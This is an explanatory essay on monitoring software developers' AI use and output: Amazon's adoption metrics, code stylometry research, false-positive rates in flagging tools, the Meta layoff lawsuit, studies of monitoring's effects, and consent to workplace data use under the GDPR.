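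Tilo advises managers to look at teams around the 10th percentile of AI adoption to learn why the tools aren't working for them, and at teams around the 90th to check that heavy use brings matching gains. The memo says engineers whose work doesn't benefit from current tools should document why and tell their manager, and calls this "a finding, not a failing". It doesn't say whether the metrics count in performance reviews or promotions. Amazon has also adopted a measure called normalised deployments, which tracks engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code. This should be harder to inflate than a token total, but someone still has to decide what counts as useful.

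Neely (2026), an adviser on technology and AI governance, points out in the comment *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)* that an engineer who follows this advice may land in the percentile that managers are watching. She would then have to trust her manager to tell a considered objection from reluctance. Neely accepts that someone has to watch the low end, but thinks that engineers who fear for their careers will keep negative findings to themselves. Management would then see high adoption and few complaints, and could easily conclude that the tools were working.

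### AI use for show

A survey from the same month suggests that the pressure reaches well beyond Amazon. Adaptavist, a company that sells software and consulting to development teams, surveyed 1,000 developers in five countries. Sugue (2026), in *Developers say AI use is driven by management pressure*, reports the results:

| Statement | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| AI use is becoming a formal performance metric | 58% |
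| I use AI more often than necessary to meet my organisation's expectations | 52% |
| My employer judges me on how much I use AI and not on the quality of my work | 47% |
| I worry that I could lose my job if I don't use AI | 37% |

Adaptavist summarised the findings by saying that half of developers use AI mainly to show management that they are adopting it. The 52% figure supports only a weaker claim, because a developer can use AI more than necessary and still use it mostly because it helps.

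The survey records what developers believe about their employers, and Sugue doesn't explain how Adaptavist found its respondents. The company also used the results to argue that employers should improve developers' working conditions and measure outcomes, so it may have had an interest in negative findings. But even if the true share were half as large, an employer's usage dashboard would still include a good deal of activity that developers did to look good on it.

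### Where team figures help

Figures for teams and companies are more useful for understanding how work flows. Demirer and colleagues, for example, found a gap between commits and releases. If a company's commits doubled while its releases stayed level, it would have reason to look for a bottleneck in testing or review, and it could find one without knowing who wrote which commit.

Company-level figures can also show differences that an industry average hides. ShiftMag's *This CTO Says 93% of Developers Use AI* describes data on 67,000 developers from November 2025 to February 2026, in which some companies had twice as many incidents affecting customers while others had 50% fewer. A manager who knows only that AI helps on average can't tell which group her company is in. She could find out from a monthly count of incidents, which doesn't require naming any developers.

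On Lena and Marek's team, the median wait for a first review might be a useful figure. If it rose from five hours to three days while Marek was on holiday, the team would learn that it relied on him too heavily and could train a second reviewer. His six merged pull requests would not have shown this. The figure still points to Marek, as team figures often point to individuals on a small team, but it prompts the team to ask how to share out the reviews.

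Teams can also game their own figures. A team told to deploy more often can release the same work in smaller portions, which may be good practice or may only raise the count. This is partly why DORA measures stability alongside speed. A team that uses the figures itself to find out where its work gets stuck has little to gain from inflating them.

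## What else can be inferred about a programmer, and who is harmed by mistakes?

The records that show a team's review times can also be used to guess things about individuals that have nothing to do with output, such as who wrote an unsigned file, when someone usually works, or whether they have lost interest in their job. Some of these guesses are surprisingly accurate in experiments. But a tool can do well in a test and still be wrong about most of the people it singles out, and its mistakes tend to affect people who don't work in the usual way.

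### Identifying an author from style

Code stylometry identifies who wrote a piece of code from habits of style. A company rarely needs it for its own commits, because Git already records a name. It matters when someone has removed the names, when a programmer contributes to an outside project under a pseudonym, or when an employer doubts that the named author did the work. *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry* (Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a programmer who doesn't want her employer to know about her side projects. It also mentions a real Verizon investigation that found an employee of a US company was outsourcing her work to programmers in China.

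Their experiment used C++ programs from Google Code Jam, an international programming contest, so they knew who had written each one. They first turned every file into a long list of numbers, called features, of three kinds:

| Kind of feature | Examples |
|---|---|
| Layout | Tabs or spaces, blank lines, whether an opening brace gets its own line |
| Lexical | Words and names the author uses, number of comments, length of lines and functions |
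| Syntactic | How deeply the author nests one structure inside another, which structures appear together |

The syntactic features come from an abstract syntax tree, a diagram of how the parts of a program fit together. Reformatting a file or deleting its comments doesn't change them. With 250 programmers and nine files each, the method produced about 120,000 features, and the researchers identified 928 of them as the most important. Only 1% of those concerned layout, while 44% were syntactic and the rest lexical. So an automatic formatter, which many teams use to make everyone's code look alike, would probably do little to hide who wrote it.

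The researchers then trained a random forest, a large set of decision trees that each vote on the author. Eight files per person, averaging 70 lines, were enough for training. On new files, the classifier identified the right author 98% of the time among 250 programmers and about 93% among 1,600. Random guessing among 250 people would be right 0.4% of the time.

Those results came from favourable conditions. The true author was always among the candidates, and the contestants had written their programs alone, whereas colleagues often edit each other's functions. A later partial replication with modified features and a modified model scored well below the original. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues also found that more skilled programmers were easier to identify, so removing names from a repository may give its best programmers the least protection.

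Newer research replaces the hand-made features with language models. Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025), in *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, fine-tuned seven models on about 12,000 pieces of code by 463 developers. One of their six datasets came from LeetCode, a site where people solve short programming exercises. On that dataset, accuracy was 94% for C# but only 64% for C++, although C++ had the most samples. The paper attributes the low C++ accuracy to many programmers having solved the same problems in much the same way. The number of candidates may matter too, since 142 people wrote the C++ samples and only four wrote the C# ones.

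The models made most of their mistakes on code by programmers who shared a style. Pieces shorter than 200 tokens carried too little information, and Ana's correction to a rounding function could easily be that short. The method therefore suits a whole module better than a single commit.

Dipongkor and colleagues list "developer profiling" among the uses of this research. A company could assign tasks based on the expertise it infers from someone's style, or test code more heavily if a less experienced developer wrote it. But their experiments tested whether a model could name the author, not whether it could judge the author's skill. They also note that the recorded author can be wrong, for instance when two people programmed together, so a company might use stylometry to "correct" the names in its code history.

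General-purpose language models could make such checks much easier. Earlier work found that these models could compare the authorship of English texts without special training, and *I Can Find You in Seconds!* (2025) tests them on source code. Someone could give a model a few known samples and an unsigned file and ask who wrote the file. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) warns that these models' reasoning is opaque and their confidence uncalibrated, so a wrong answer may come with as much confidence as a right one. A manager might have no way to tell whether the answer was right.

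### When an assistant writes the code

AI-written code has a style too. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* uses stylometry to identify which model wrote a program. If Ana and Jonas both let the same assistant write most of their functions, their code would probably become more alike, and a classifier would learn more about the assistant than about either of them.

A programmer could also use a language model to hide that they wrote a piece of code. Pordanesh and Tan (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rewrite code to hide its author from a random forest classifier. One difficulty was keeping the code working, though both models are old and newer ones would probably break less. Dipongkor and colleagues found that disguises succeeded more often when they changed more of the code, for example by removing comments or altering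 the order in which a program does things. An assistant that rewrites code thoroughly makes many of these changes at once.

This makes people harder to identify, but also creates a new way to accuse them wrongly. An employer that compared a developer's recent code with her older work, as in the outsourcing case, might see a sudden change of style. That could mean she had paid someone else to do her job, or that she had started using the assistant her employer bought. The assistant also keeps a sample of her own writing, because she still types the prompts herself.

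### Working hours, mood and gender

Working hours are the easiest of these to infer, because every commit records the time and time zone. A year of Ana's commits would show when she usually starts, how often she works at weekends and probably when she took her holidays. The pattern could also suggest things she never told her employer. Someone who never commits between Friday evening and Saturday evening may be keeping the Sabbath, and a gap every second Tuesday morning may be a medical appointment.

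Commit times can also mislead. They show when a programmer saved a change, so code she wrote in the afternoon can look like evening work if she commits it after dinner. Scripts can make commits while she sleeps. Codabux and colleagues point out that even active projects may do some of their work outside GitHub, and that repository data can show correlations but not causes.

Ordinary software vocabulary may confuse sentiment analysis tools, because programmers use words like "kill", "abort" and "fatal" without being upset. If people labelled the test messages by reading them, a tool's accuracy figure measures how well it agrees with those readers, who may not have known how the writer felt. Stress is even harder to detect, because a developer under stress may write less, leaving the tool little text to classify. European law bans some uses of AI to infer emotions at work.

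Software can guess gender from a first name or a profile picture. The guess fails for names such as Andrea, which is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's in Germany, and for many Chinese names in Latin letters. A tool with only two gender categories will also misclassify every non-binary developer. A company might have a good reason to want gender data, such as checking whether reviewers reject women's code more often, but it could ask people directly and let them decline. Developers who agree to let an assistant read their commits have not obviously agreed to any of these guesses.

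Eye movements give a more direct view of attention than text does. In *EYEMULATOR*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used eye-tracking recordings of 27 programmers reading and writing Java to improve small code models. The equipment recorded each person's gaze 120 times a second, and the researchers treated a pause of at least a tenth of a second as attention to the code being looked at. They used these pauses to work out which kinds of code programmers look at most and how their eyes move from one kind to another, then trained the models to give more weight to the code that drew attention.

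All six models improved on all three tasks, by 1.4% to 34.4% over ordinary training. The researchers reported a selected run for each combination of model and task, which probably makes the gains look larger than a typical user would get. The training needed only the general statistics, which the researchers could apply to code that had no eye-tracking data.

The raw recordings are far more sensitive than those statistics. They could show an employer which line a developer stared at for a minute, and a manager might mistake that for confusion when the developer had just found a bug. A company that recorded its staff to improve an assistant would therefore also hold material it could use for surveillance, even if it had never intended to.

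### False flags among 1,000 developers

Imagine that a company has 1,000 developers and that 5% of them are truly disengaged. It buys a tool that catches 80% of the disengaged developers and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. The results would look like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengaged | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Engaged | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

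Of the 135 people flagged, only 40, or about 30%, are disengaged. The other 95 are doing their jobs. The tool performs reasonably well on each group separately, but engaged developers outnumber disengaged ones 19 to 1, so wrongly flagging a small share of engaged developers produces more flags than correctly flagging a large share of disengaged ones.

The same tool would seem much better or worse at a company with a different share of disengaged staff:

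| Truly disengaged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 89% |

A vendor could test its product on a group in which half the people were disengaged and truthfully report that 89% of its flags were correct. At a company where only 5% of developers were disengaged, about 30% of the same tool's flags would be correct. If that company had 1,000 developers, the tool could wrongly flag only about four of the 950 engaged ones, or less than 0.5%, for nine in ten flags to be correct.

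Readers can't do this calculation for the "ghost engineers" claim because it came without a false-positive rate. The same calculation applies to stylometry. If one developer in a group of 1,000 were secretly outsourcing her work, a check that wrongly flagged 2% of honest developers would flag about 20 of them.

In the first example, a flagged developer is still about six times as likely to be disengaged as one picked at random. That could justify asking her how things are going, provided the manager knows that most flagged developers are not disengaged, but it would be a very poor reason to dismiss her.

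Running the tool again helps less than it seems to, because its mistakes often have lasting causes. A developer who is wrongly flagged because she spends most of her week helping colleagues will probably do the same next quarter. The tool will then repeat its error, and the second flag will look like confirmation of the first.

### Whose work looks like disengagement

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 150 of the 950 engaged developers work part-time, have been on leave or spend much of their time mentoring, and the tool wrongly flags 40% of them, or 60 people. If it also wrongly flags 35 of the other 800, the total is still 95 and the overall rate is still 10%. But the group of 150 receives 63% of the false flags while making up only 16% of the engaged developers.

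These numbers are invented, but it's easy to see how such differences could arise:

| Developer | What the records show | What a tool may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Works three days a week | Fewer commits, no replies on two weekdays | Low output, slow to respond |
| Has come back from leave | Months without activity | Falling engagement |
| Writes in a second language | Short or blunt comments, or few of them | Hostility, or little interest in the team |
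| Mentors colleagues | Many reviews and calls, little code | Low output |
| Maintains old code | Small changes to fragile files | Slow and prone to errors |

Some of these errors are easy to correct. An employer can divide a part-time developer's output by the hours she works, or exclude weeks when someone was on leave from the calculation. The software would need the dates of the leave but not the reason for it.

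Other errors are harder to correct. A mentor may do their most useful work on a phone call that no system records. A maintainer can look careless because the usual method of tracing bugs attributes each bug to whoever last changed the faulty lines, and maintainers change the lines that break most often. The employer would have to record everyone's first language to make allowances for second-language writers.

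Individual developers can't easily detect these patterns. A developer with a low score can see her own record, but she would need her colleagues' scores to find out whether the tool scores people like her more harshly.

### The lawsuit against Meta

This problem is central to a lawsuit against Meta. In the spring of 2026, the company announced about 8,000 layoffs, roughly a tenth of its workforce. Twenty-six of the people selected sued anonymously in a federal court in California on 13 July. Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication, describes the case as apparently the first against a major US company over the alleged use of AI in layoffs.

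The plaintiffs allege that Meta relied on a "constellation" of internal AI systems to score, rank and select people, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*. The systems named in the complaint include an assistant called Metamate, "second brain" agents trained on employees' messages and documents, dashboards of AI token use, and a productivity score based on keystrokes, screen content, browser history and email. The plaintiffs deny that the layoff list reflected the "considered judgment of managers who knew the work", according to Ars Technica's *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans* (2026).

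Some of the same data allegedly went into building AI tools. According to The Next Web's *Meta sued by 26 employees who say its AI systems targeted workers*, the complaint says that an engineer announced a monitoring programme in an inconspicuous internal post and that at least some teams were not asked for consent.

The central claim concerns leave. *26 Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of using AI* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026) quotes the complaint's argument that many of the scores "cannot be accumulated by an employee who is on protected medical or family leave". According to the law firm Holland & Hart, one plaintiff alleges that her AI-adoption score fell because the system treated her time away as a gap. A simple yearly average would have the same effect. A developer who uses 10 million tokens a month for nine months and then takes three months' leave averages 7.5 million a month over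 the year, even though her usage never changed while she was working.

The plaintiffs also argue that such scores disadvantage women because women take more pregnancy and caregiving leave. Eight of the 26 plaintiffs are women who had taken maternity or pregnancy-related leave, and four are men who had taken parental leave. All 26 had taken some form of protected leave, but that can't show that Meta selected leave-takers more often, because the suit is about leave. Testing that claim would require comparing the share of leave-takers who lost their jobs with the share of other employees who did.

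Meta says that the claims "lack merit" and that people, not AI, made the decisions. Linh Doan, a human resources director, declared to the court that business leaders had used neutral criteria: job level, past performance ratings, tenure, location, job function, specialised skills and the efficiency of reporting lines. Doan also said that Meta had not selected any of the plaintiffs because of leave or disability. Wiessner, in *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you, proving it is*, adds that the company denies basing layoffs or performance reviews on AI usage.

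The two accounts conflict most directly over those past ratings. Carrier Management reports the plaintiffs' claim that performance reviews depended partly on how far employees had adopted AI. If that were true, a manager could choose people for layoff without looking at an AI dashboard and still rely on its numbers, because they would already have affected the ratings. If Meta is right that AI usage played no part in reviews, token counts could not have influenced the decision that way. Meta's internal token leaderboard shows that someone there was counting tokens, but not that anyone used the counts to choose whom to lay off.

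On 17 July, Judge William Orrick refused to halt the layoffs. He found that the case raised "serious questions going to the merits" but that the plaintiffs had not shown they were likely to win. He wrote that they "were not in the rooms where it happened" and had no evidence to rebut Meta's account. He also held that an arbitrator could later compensate people for lost pay, health cover and shares. He was less certain about four plaintiffs on work visas sponsored by Meta. They would have 60 days to find a new sponsor, change their status or leave the country, and could not work in the meantime.

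At a hearing on 24 August, Orrick said the plaintiffs were also unlikely to win a longer-lasting order to preserve their jobs and benefits, as Miller (2026) reports in *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*. He thought their claims probably belonged in arbitration, a private process the employees had agreed to use for workplace disputes. No court had yet decided whether the allegations were true.

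Arbitration makes an unequal error rate especially hard to prove, because each employee brings a separate, confidential case. Christine Webber, a workers' lawyer not involved in the suit, told Wiessner that someone who proved a system discriminatory would have "no way of sharing that information with other employees". But the plaintiffs can ask an arbitrator for an independent audit of the layoffs. An auditor with access to the full list could compare how often Meta selected people who had taken leave with how often it selected everyone else.

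## What does monitoring do to developers and their work?

Monitoring can also affect developers whom no tool flags, because people may work differently once they know they are being monitored. Employers usually hope they will work better. Psychologists have studied the effects of monitoring since the 1980s, mostly in call centres and laboratories. On average, they have found no gain in performance, slightly lower job satisfaction and slightly more stress. Developers do a different kind of work, so these results apply to them only in part.

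### Effects on performance, stress and satisfaction

*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) is a meta-analysis, which combines many studies into one estimate. It covers 63 studies of electronic monitoring, with 70 separate samples. It reports each effect as a correlation, r, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 or −1 when one perfectly predicts the other.

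| Outcome | Samples | People | Average r | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | 3,258 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Stress | 34 | 8,194 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | 32 | 9,497 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 11 | 2,815 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

Counterproductive behaviour means deliberate breaches of an employer's rules or aims, such as working less than agreed, wasting resources or humiliating a colleague.

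These effects are small on average. An r of 0.11 means monitoring accounts for about 1% of the variation in stress. But the effect on stress varied widely between studies, with a standard deviation of 0.18, so some forms of monitoring probably cause a good deal of stress and others cause none.

The rise in stress appeared in real workplaces (r = 0.16) but not in laboratories (r = 0.00). Laboratory monitoring often has no effect on pay and ends quickly. In one experiment, students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. However, most workplace studies did not randomly assign people to monitoring, and employers find simple, repetitive work easiest to monitor. Some of the extra stress may therefore come from the jobs rather than the monitoring.

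The estimate for performance is so close to zero that a large average gain from monitoring is very unlikely. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) is a similar analysis, and its 2022 version covers more than 23,000 people, including office workers, call-centre staff and police on patrol. According to Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity*, the 2022 version also found no correlation between monitoring and performance, and every type of monitoring tended to increase stress. The two teams probably drew on many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent results would be.

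Some studies find a benefit. *The Invisible Eye?* describes call-centre data in which employees handled calls better when less time passed between assessments. That result concerns how often an employer monitors, and doesn't show how the same employees would have done without monitoring. König, who worked on both the 2022 analysis and a 2025 review of the field, told Scientific American that workers may improve briefly but get used to the monitoring and return to their normal routines.

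### Monitoring by AI and by people

Half of the studies Siegel and colleagues combined date from 2009 or earlier, long before software could read someone's work and comment on it. In *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, Schlund and Zitek (2024) ran four experiments to test whether people react differently to AI and human monitors.

In the first study, 107 people recalled one experience of being monitored by AI and one of being monitored by a person. They remembered feeling less autonomy under AI, averaging 2.81 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.32 under a person (d = 0.32, about a third of a standard deviation). They also reported a stronger wish to resist the AI, for instance by gaming it.

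The next two experiments measured behaviour. Students on a Zoom call thought up themes for a theme park, believing that either an AI or a research assistant was monitoring them. After three minutes, every group received a message that it was not producing enough ideas. Each student then had five minutes alone to invent attractions for the park. Among 157 students, those who believed an AI was monitoring them produced 6.07 ideas on average, and the others produced 8.37 (d = 0.52). A repeat with 117 people made the two conditions more alike, for example by delivering the message in writing to both groups. The averages were 6.18 under AI monitoring and 7.74 under human monitoring (d = 0.43).

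The "AI" was only a Zoom account that the researchers had created, so the experiments tested what people believe about AI monitoring. A reaction to an unfair message also may not last through years in a job. Every participant was monitored, so the results can't show whether AI monitoring lowers performance below its normal level. Schlund and Zitek had expected the loss of autonomy to explain the difference. It statistically accounted for participants' greater criticism of the surveillance, but not for their producing fewer ideas.

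In the fourth experiment, 814 adults imagined working in telephone sales. They read that an AI or a person would analyse some of their calls, either to evaluate them or to give them feedback for their development. They then rated their autonomy and their intention to quit from 1 to 7.

| Monitor and purpose | Autonomy | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|
| AI, to evaluate | 2.49 | 5.20 |
| Person, to evaluate | 2.85 | 4.92 |
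| AI, for development | 3.18 | 4.34 |
| Person, for development | 3.03 | 4.55 |

The purpose of the monitoring mattered more than whether an AI or a human did it. When the feedback was meant to help people develop, there was no statistically significant difference between AI and human monitoring. Even then, autonomy ratings stayed below 4, the midpoint of the scale.

Five earlier experiments had the opposite result. In *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*, Raveendhran and Fast (2021) found that people accepted tracking more readily when only technology carried it out, because they worried less about being judged. Raveendhran and Fast suggest that employees may accept tracking if they experience it as feedback rather than surveillance, which would fit the fourth experiment. A developer might well prefer to hear from a private tool, rather than from her manager, that she is slow to answer reviews.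 She might still object if the tool sent her score to the manager. Most of the software that employers buy does something like this. Copilot's usage reports, for instance, go to administrators.

### From call centres to software teams

Siegel and colleagues warn that most of their evidence comes from call centres and laboratories, and that many of the participants were students or clerical workers. Monitoring probably affects developers' stress and satisfaction in the same direction, because these effects seem to depend more on how people feel about being watched than on the task. It is less certain that the result for performance applies to developers. A call centre can record most of what its agents do, but a repository leaves out much of a developer's planning, reading and mentoring, so developers have more unrecorded work to neglect.

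Many of the older studies also compared monitoring with no monitoring, but developers have long worked in repositories that record every commit. A new dashboard mainly changes who looks at those records and what they do with them, and the meta-analyses don't isolate the effect of that change.

Many developers in the Adaptavist survey said they used AI more than necessary because their employers expected it. But the question didn't separate the effect of having their AI use counted from the effect of being told to use AI.

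Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. *Can My Boss See This?* (Heil, 2026), an essay by a consultant who runs Copilot workshops, quotes several of its passages about monitoring. In one, an operations supervisor began each day with an AI report on the output and error rate of each member of a 12-person team that extracted information from documents. If someone fell behind, he could ask them, "Okay, what happened this hour?"

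At another company, an AI agent scored customer-service conversations on dozens of measures and sent the results to a dashboard. The agent's model was two years old, and managers didn't take the scores seriously. Their staff may have worried anyway, particularly if nobody told them how little the scores mattered to managers.

Executives told Anthropic they valued more accurate feedback but saw a risk of surveillance. One spoke of a "panopticon effect", after a prison design in which inmates can't tell whether a guard is watching and so behave as if one always is. Heil says people in his workshops often ask whether their boss can see what they do with Copilot. He suspects those who are unsure choose safer prompts and try fewer things, though he admits he can't know what they're thinking.

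The sample limits what these interviews can show, because Anthropic chose its own customers rather than a random group of companies. The passages on monitoring also mostly give managers' views, and they concern document processing and customer service more than programming.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the subject. *Anthropic 推出 Claude 智慧報告 監控員工 AI 使用引發倫理爭議* (何, 2026) describes reports, introduced by the end of October 2026, that show companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan how their teams use Claude. The reports analyse conversations, identify obstacles staff face, and label some work "personal or off-topic" or "no usable output". Administrators can filter them by team and by product, including Claude Code. Anthropic says that employers should not use them to assess individuals or make employment decisions. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Debuts Tool for Your Boss to Spy on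 Your Claude Chats*, calls the product a surveillance tool and links it to the company's effort to win business customers before going public. The interview study includes unflattering remarks about monitoring, but Anthropic is not a neutral judge of the reports' effects because it sells them.

### Asking for help

A developer who asks a basic question in a team channel shows everyone there what she doesn't know. If her employer also analyses the channel, she may instead ask a friend privately or try to work it out alone. Her colleagues then miss an answer that could have helped them.

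It is plausible that monitored developers ask fewer questions, but the evidence is indirect. Jeske and Santuzzi (2015), in *Monitoring what and how*, surveyed 190 student workers and found that close monitoring, including the recording of chat and phone calls, was associated with lower job satisfaction and weaker commitment to the employer. The survey measured attitudes and doesn't show whether anyone asked fewer questions.

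Coding assistants also give developers another reason to stop asking colleagues for help. *Anthropic Publishes Internal Research* (2025), an outside summary of a study of Anthropic's own engineers, notes that some of them consult colleagues less often because they can ask Claude. If a company introduced an assistant and a monitoring dashboard in the same month and then saw fewer questions in its help channel, it couldn't tell which had caused the drop without comparing teams that had the same assistant but different monitoring.

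### Avoiding slow or risky work

There is better evidence that people concentrate on whatever their employer measures. Siegel and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Stanton and Julian in which employees focused on the monitored parts of their work and ignored the rest. This may be one reason monitoring doesn't raise overall performance, since losses in the neglected work can cancel out gains in the monitored work.

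Scientific American describes a 2020 study that found electronically monitored truck drivers were less likely to exceed the daily limit on driving hours but more likely to crash. They may have hurried to finish within the limit, though the article gives no cause.

Developers can face an incentive similar to the truck drivers', even though the work has little in common. Suppose Ana can spend two weeks repairing the fragile module behind the invoice errors, or close ten easy tickets in the same time. If her employer counts tickets, the repair will make her look slow, and any new fault it causes may be recorded under her name. So she may leave the module alone, even though the repair would help the whole team. The findings on the drivers and the employees in the 2002 study don't show how many developers would make that choice.

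### Working for the record

Some monitored workers try to look busy. Ravid told Scientific American that workers find ways around monitoring, such as tapping the keyboard now and then while reading a book at lunch. Some Amazon staff did something similar, at greater expense, when they ran pointless agent tasks to climb a ranking.

Monitoring changes how some developers write. An engineering executive told Anthropic that people now want their work to be "legible to the agents your manager uses". The Irish Times' *Do we really want to make everything we do at work readable* (2026) describes growing pressure on staff to communicate in ways that let AI collect the information. Writing this way can do some good, because a decision recorded clearly in a ticket helps the next programmer as well as the assistant. But a developer who expects software to score her comments may leave out her doubts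 about a colleague's design.

People can hide their work from the record too. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026) recounts a case from Anthropic's interviews in which an executive found that staff wouldn't say how much time AI saved them, because they wanted to spend the ten hours a week they had gained walking their dogs. They had reason to keep quiet, since 55% of the AI uses with a clear benefit raised the company's output and 19% cut its costs, while only 7% directly benefited employees. An employer that claims every saved hour may therefore never hear about its most useful workflows.

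### Losing trust

Siegel and colleagues suggest that employees may see monitoring as a sign of distrust and treat their employer worse in return. The small correlation between monitoring and counterproductive behaviour fits this explanation, but it could also arise if employers monitor more closely where staff already break the rules. All but one of the samples used to calculate the correlation came from workplaces, where researchers can't easily tell cause from effect.

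More recent research also links algorithmic monitoring with distrust. In *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance*, van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025) surveyed 435 European crowdworkers, who do paid tasks through online platforms, in three waves. Surveillance was associated with less trust, a weaker sense of fairness and more concern about privacy, especially when workers felt that the system judged their actions out of context. Developers could easily have the same complaint about a score that counts a late commit but doesn't account for the developer's sick child. However, most developers on a team can explain the context to a manager, while crowdworkers may never meet one.

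### When the effects are milder

Transparency seems to help. Ravid and colleagues found more positive attitudes where organisations monitored openly and less invasively. Ravid told Scientific American that workers who understood how their employer monitored them and would use the data also had a greater sense of fairness and more job satisfaction. But stress tended to rise with every type of monitoring, so a clear explanation may make monitoring feel fairer but not harmless.

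The evidence on feedback is mixed. Feedback for development did better than evaluation in Schlund and Zitek's fourth experiment, where people only imagined the job. Siegel and colleagues found the reverse for monitoring systems that gave feedback of any kind:

| Outcome | r with feedback | r without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.31 | −0.10 |
| Stress | 0.27 | −0.02 |

Only two samples with feedback measured satisfaction, and only four measured stress. All but one of these six came from real workplaces, while every sample without feedback came from a laboratory, so the differences in the table may be partly due to the setting. The feedback may also have been of little use. A system that tells people how much they have done adds pressure but doesn't show them how to improve. There were too few studies to test whether feedback meant to help people improve had a better effect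 on satisfaction or stress.

Monitoring was also more strongly associated with lower job satisfaction when it came with performance targets (r = −0.25) than when it did not (r = −0.08), but only two samples, totaling 120 people, included targets. This limited evidence gives employers some reason to be wary of adding a weekly quota to a dashboard that tracks AI use.

The way managers explain monitoring can also change its effect. In a 2024 study of remote workers on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, the productivity of top performers fell by nearly 20% when they were given the option to turn off the monitoring software but weren't told why. It didn't fall when they learned that they had earned the option through their impressive output. The researchers concluded that companies might gain more by spending on good managers than on monitoring software.

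Giving staff a say in the design might also help. Michele Molè, an employment law researcher at the University of Groningen, told Scientific American that vendors should have to work with both companies and their employees to fit each product to specific needs. Heil would let people see and challenge the reports about themselves. These are recommendations, not measured effects, but Heil's would at least let a developer explain that she had spent a month with little recorded activity reviewing other people's code.

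## Can developers meaningfully consent to being recorded and learned from?

An employer that analyses its repositories or switches on a usage dashboard may see no reason to ask developers first. Its argument would go roughly like this:

1. The company owns the code and the computers on which developers write it.
2. It needs the records for security, to control costs and to assess staff fairly.
3. It tells staff what it records.
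4. It may therefore use the records as it sees fit.

The first three statements are often at least partly true, but they don't support a conclusion as broad as the fourth.

### Ownership, need and notice

An employer generally owns the copyright in code that its staff write for their jobs, so it can sell or delete the code without asking them. But copyright covers the text of the program, not the fact that a particular developer was still working at 23:10. Under the GDPR, that fact is the developer's personal data, whoever owns the file that contains it. Similarly, a hospital may own the computer that holds a patient's notes, but that doesn't make it free to show them to the patient's boss.

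A company has good reason to know who changed its software, since someone has to repair it later. That justifies looking up who wrote a function, but not ranking the authors or giving another firm a record of their working hours along with a licence to the code.

An employer that owns a laptop has a say over what software runs on it. But a laptop used at home also receives personal messages, such as those about a sick child, and the people who write to its user may work for other employers.

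How much data an employer needs depends on why it is collecting it. Investigators may need to know which account copied a repository at 3 a.m., but they don't need a weekly chart of everyone's commits. To control costs, a company can usually start with team totals and check individual accounts only when their spending is unusual.

Fair assessment is the weakest of the three reasons, because most available numbers measure a developer's work poorly. Still, a manager without records may judge people by how confidently they talk in meetings, and a developer accused of doing nothing could use her commits to defend herself. That is a good argument for letting developers bring their own records to an appraisal, but a weaker one for collecting scores on everyone in advance.

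Telling staff about monitoring lets them adjust to it but doesn't give them a choice, and in the United States they often have none. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor quoted in Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), explains that no federal law limits worker surveillance and that state laws require employers at most to inform workers in broad terms. A developer who read on her first day that the company "may monitor its systems" could hardly have guessed that it would train a model on her review comments three years later.

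Staying in a job is poor evidence that a developer agrees to being recorded and learned from. An employer could argue that skilled programmers who object can find other jobs. Some can, but others would lose health cover or a work visa by leaving, and the next employer may use the same software. People also stay in jobs while objecting strongly to something about them.

### What counts as consent

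The GDPR sets a much higher standard for consent. A person must agree through a clear action, so silence or a box ticked in advance doesn't count. A setting that stays on until someone turns it off, like GitHub's training setting for individual subscribers, would therefore not be enough by itself, though a company may have another legal ground for using the data. The consent must also meet four conditions:

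| Condition | Meaning | Example for a software team |
|---|---|---|
| Freely given | The person can refuse without suffering for it | Ana's pay, tasks and appraisal stay the same if she says no |
| Specific | The person agrees to a particular purpose | Agreeing to a codebase index doesn't cover a reliability score |
| Informed | The person knows who will use the data and why | Ana knows whether an outside vendor will train on her comments |
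| Withdrawable | Withdrawing is as easy as agreeing, at any time | If one click switched the feature on, one click switches it off |

The first condition is the hardest to meet at work. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, considers it unlikely that employees can refuse their employer without fearing some disadvantage. Its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent* therefore conclude that consent should not be the legal basis for most uses of employees' data.

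The board allows exceptions where refusing has no consequences at all. In its example, a film crew wants to record part of an office, so the employer asks the people who sit there for permission. Anyone who declines gets an equivalent desk elsewhere in the building during filming.

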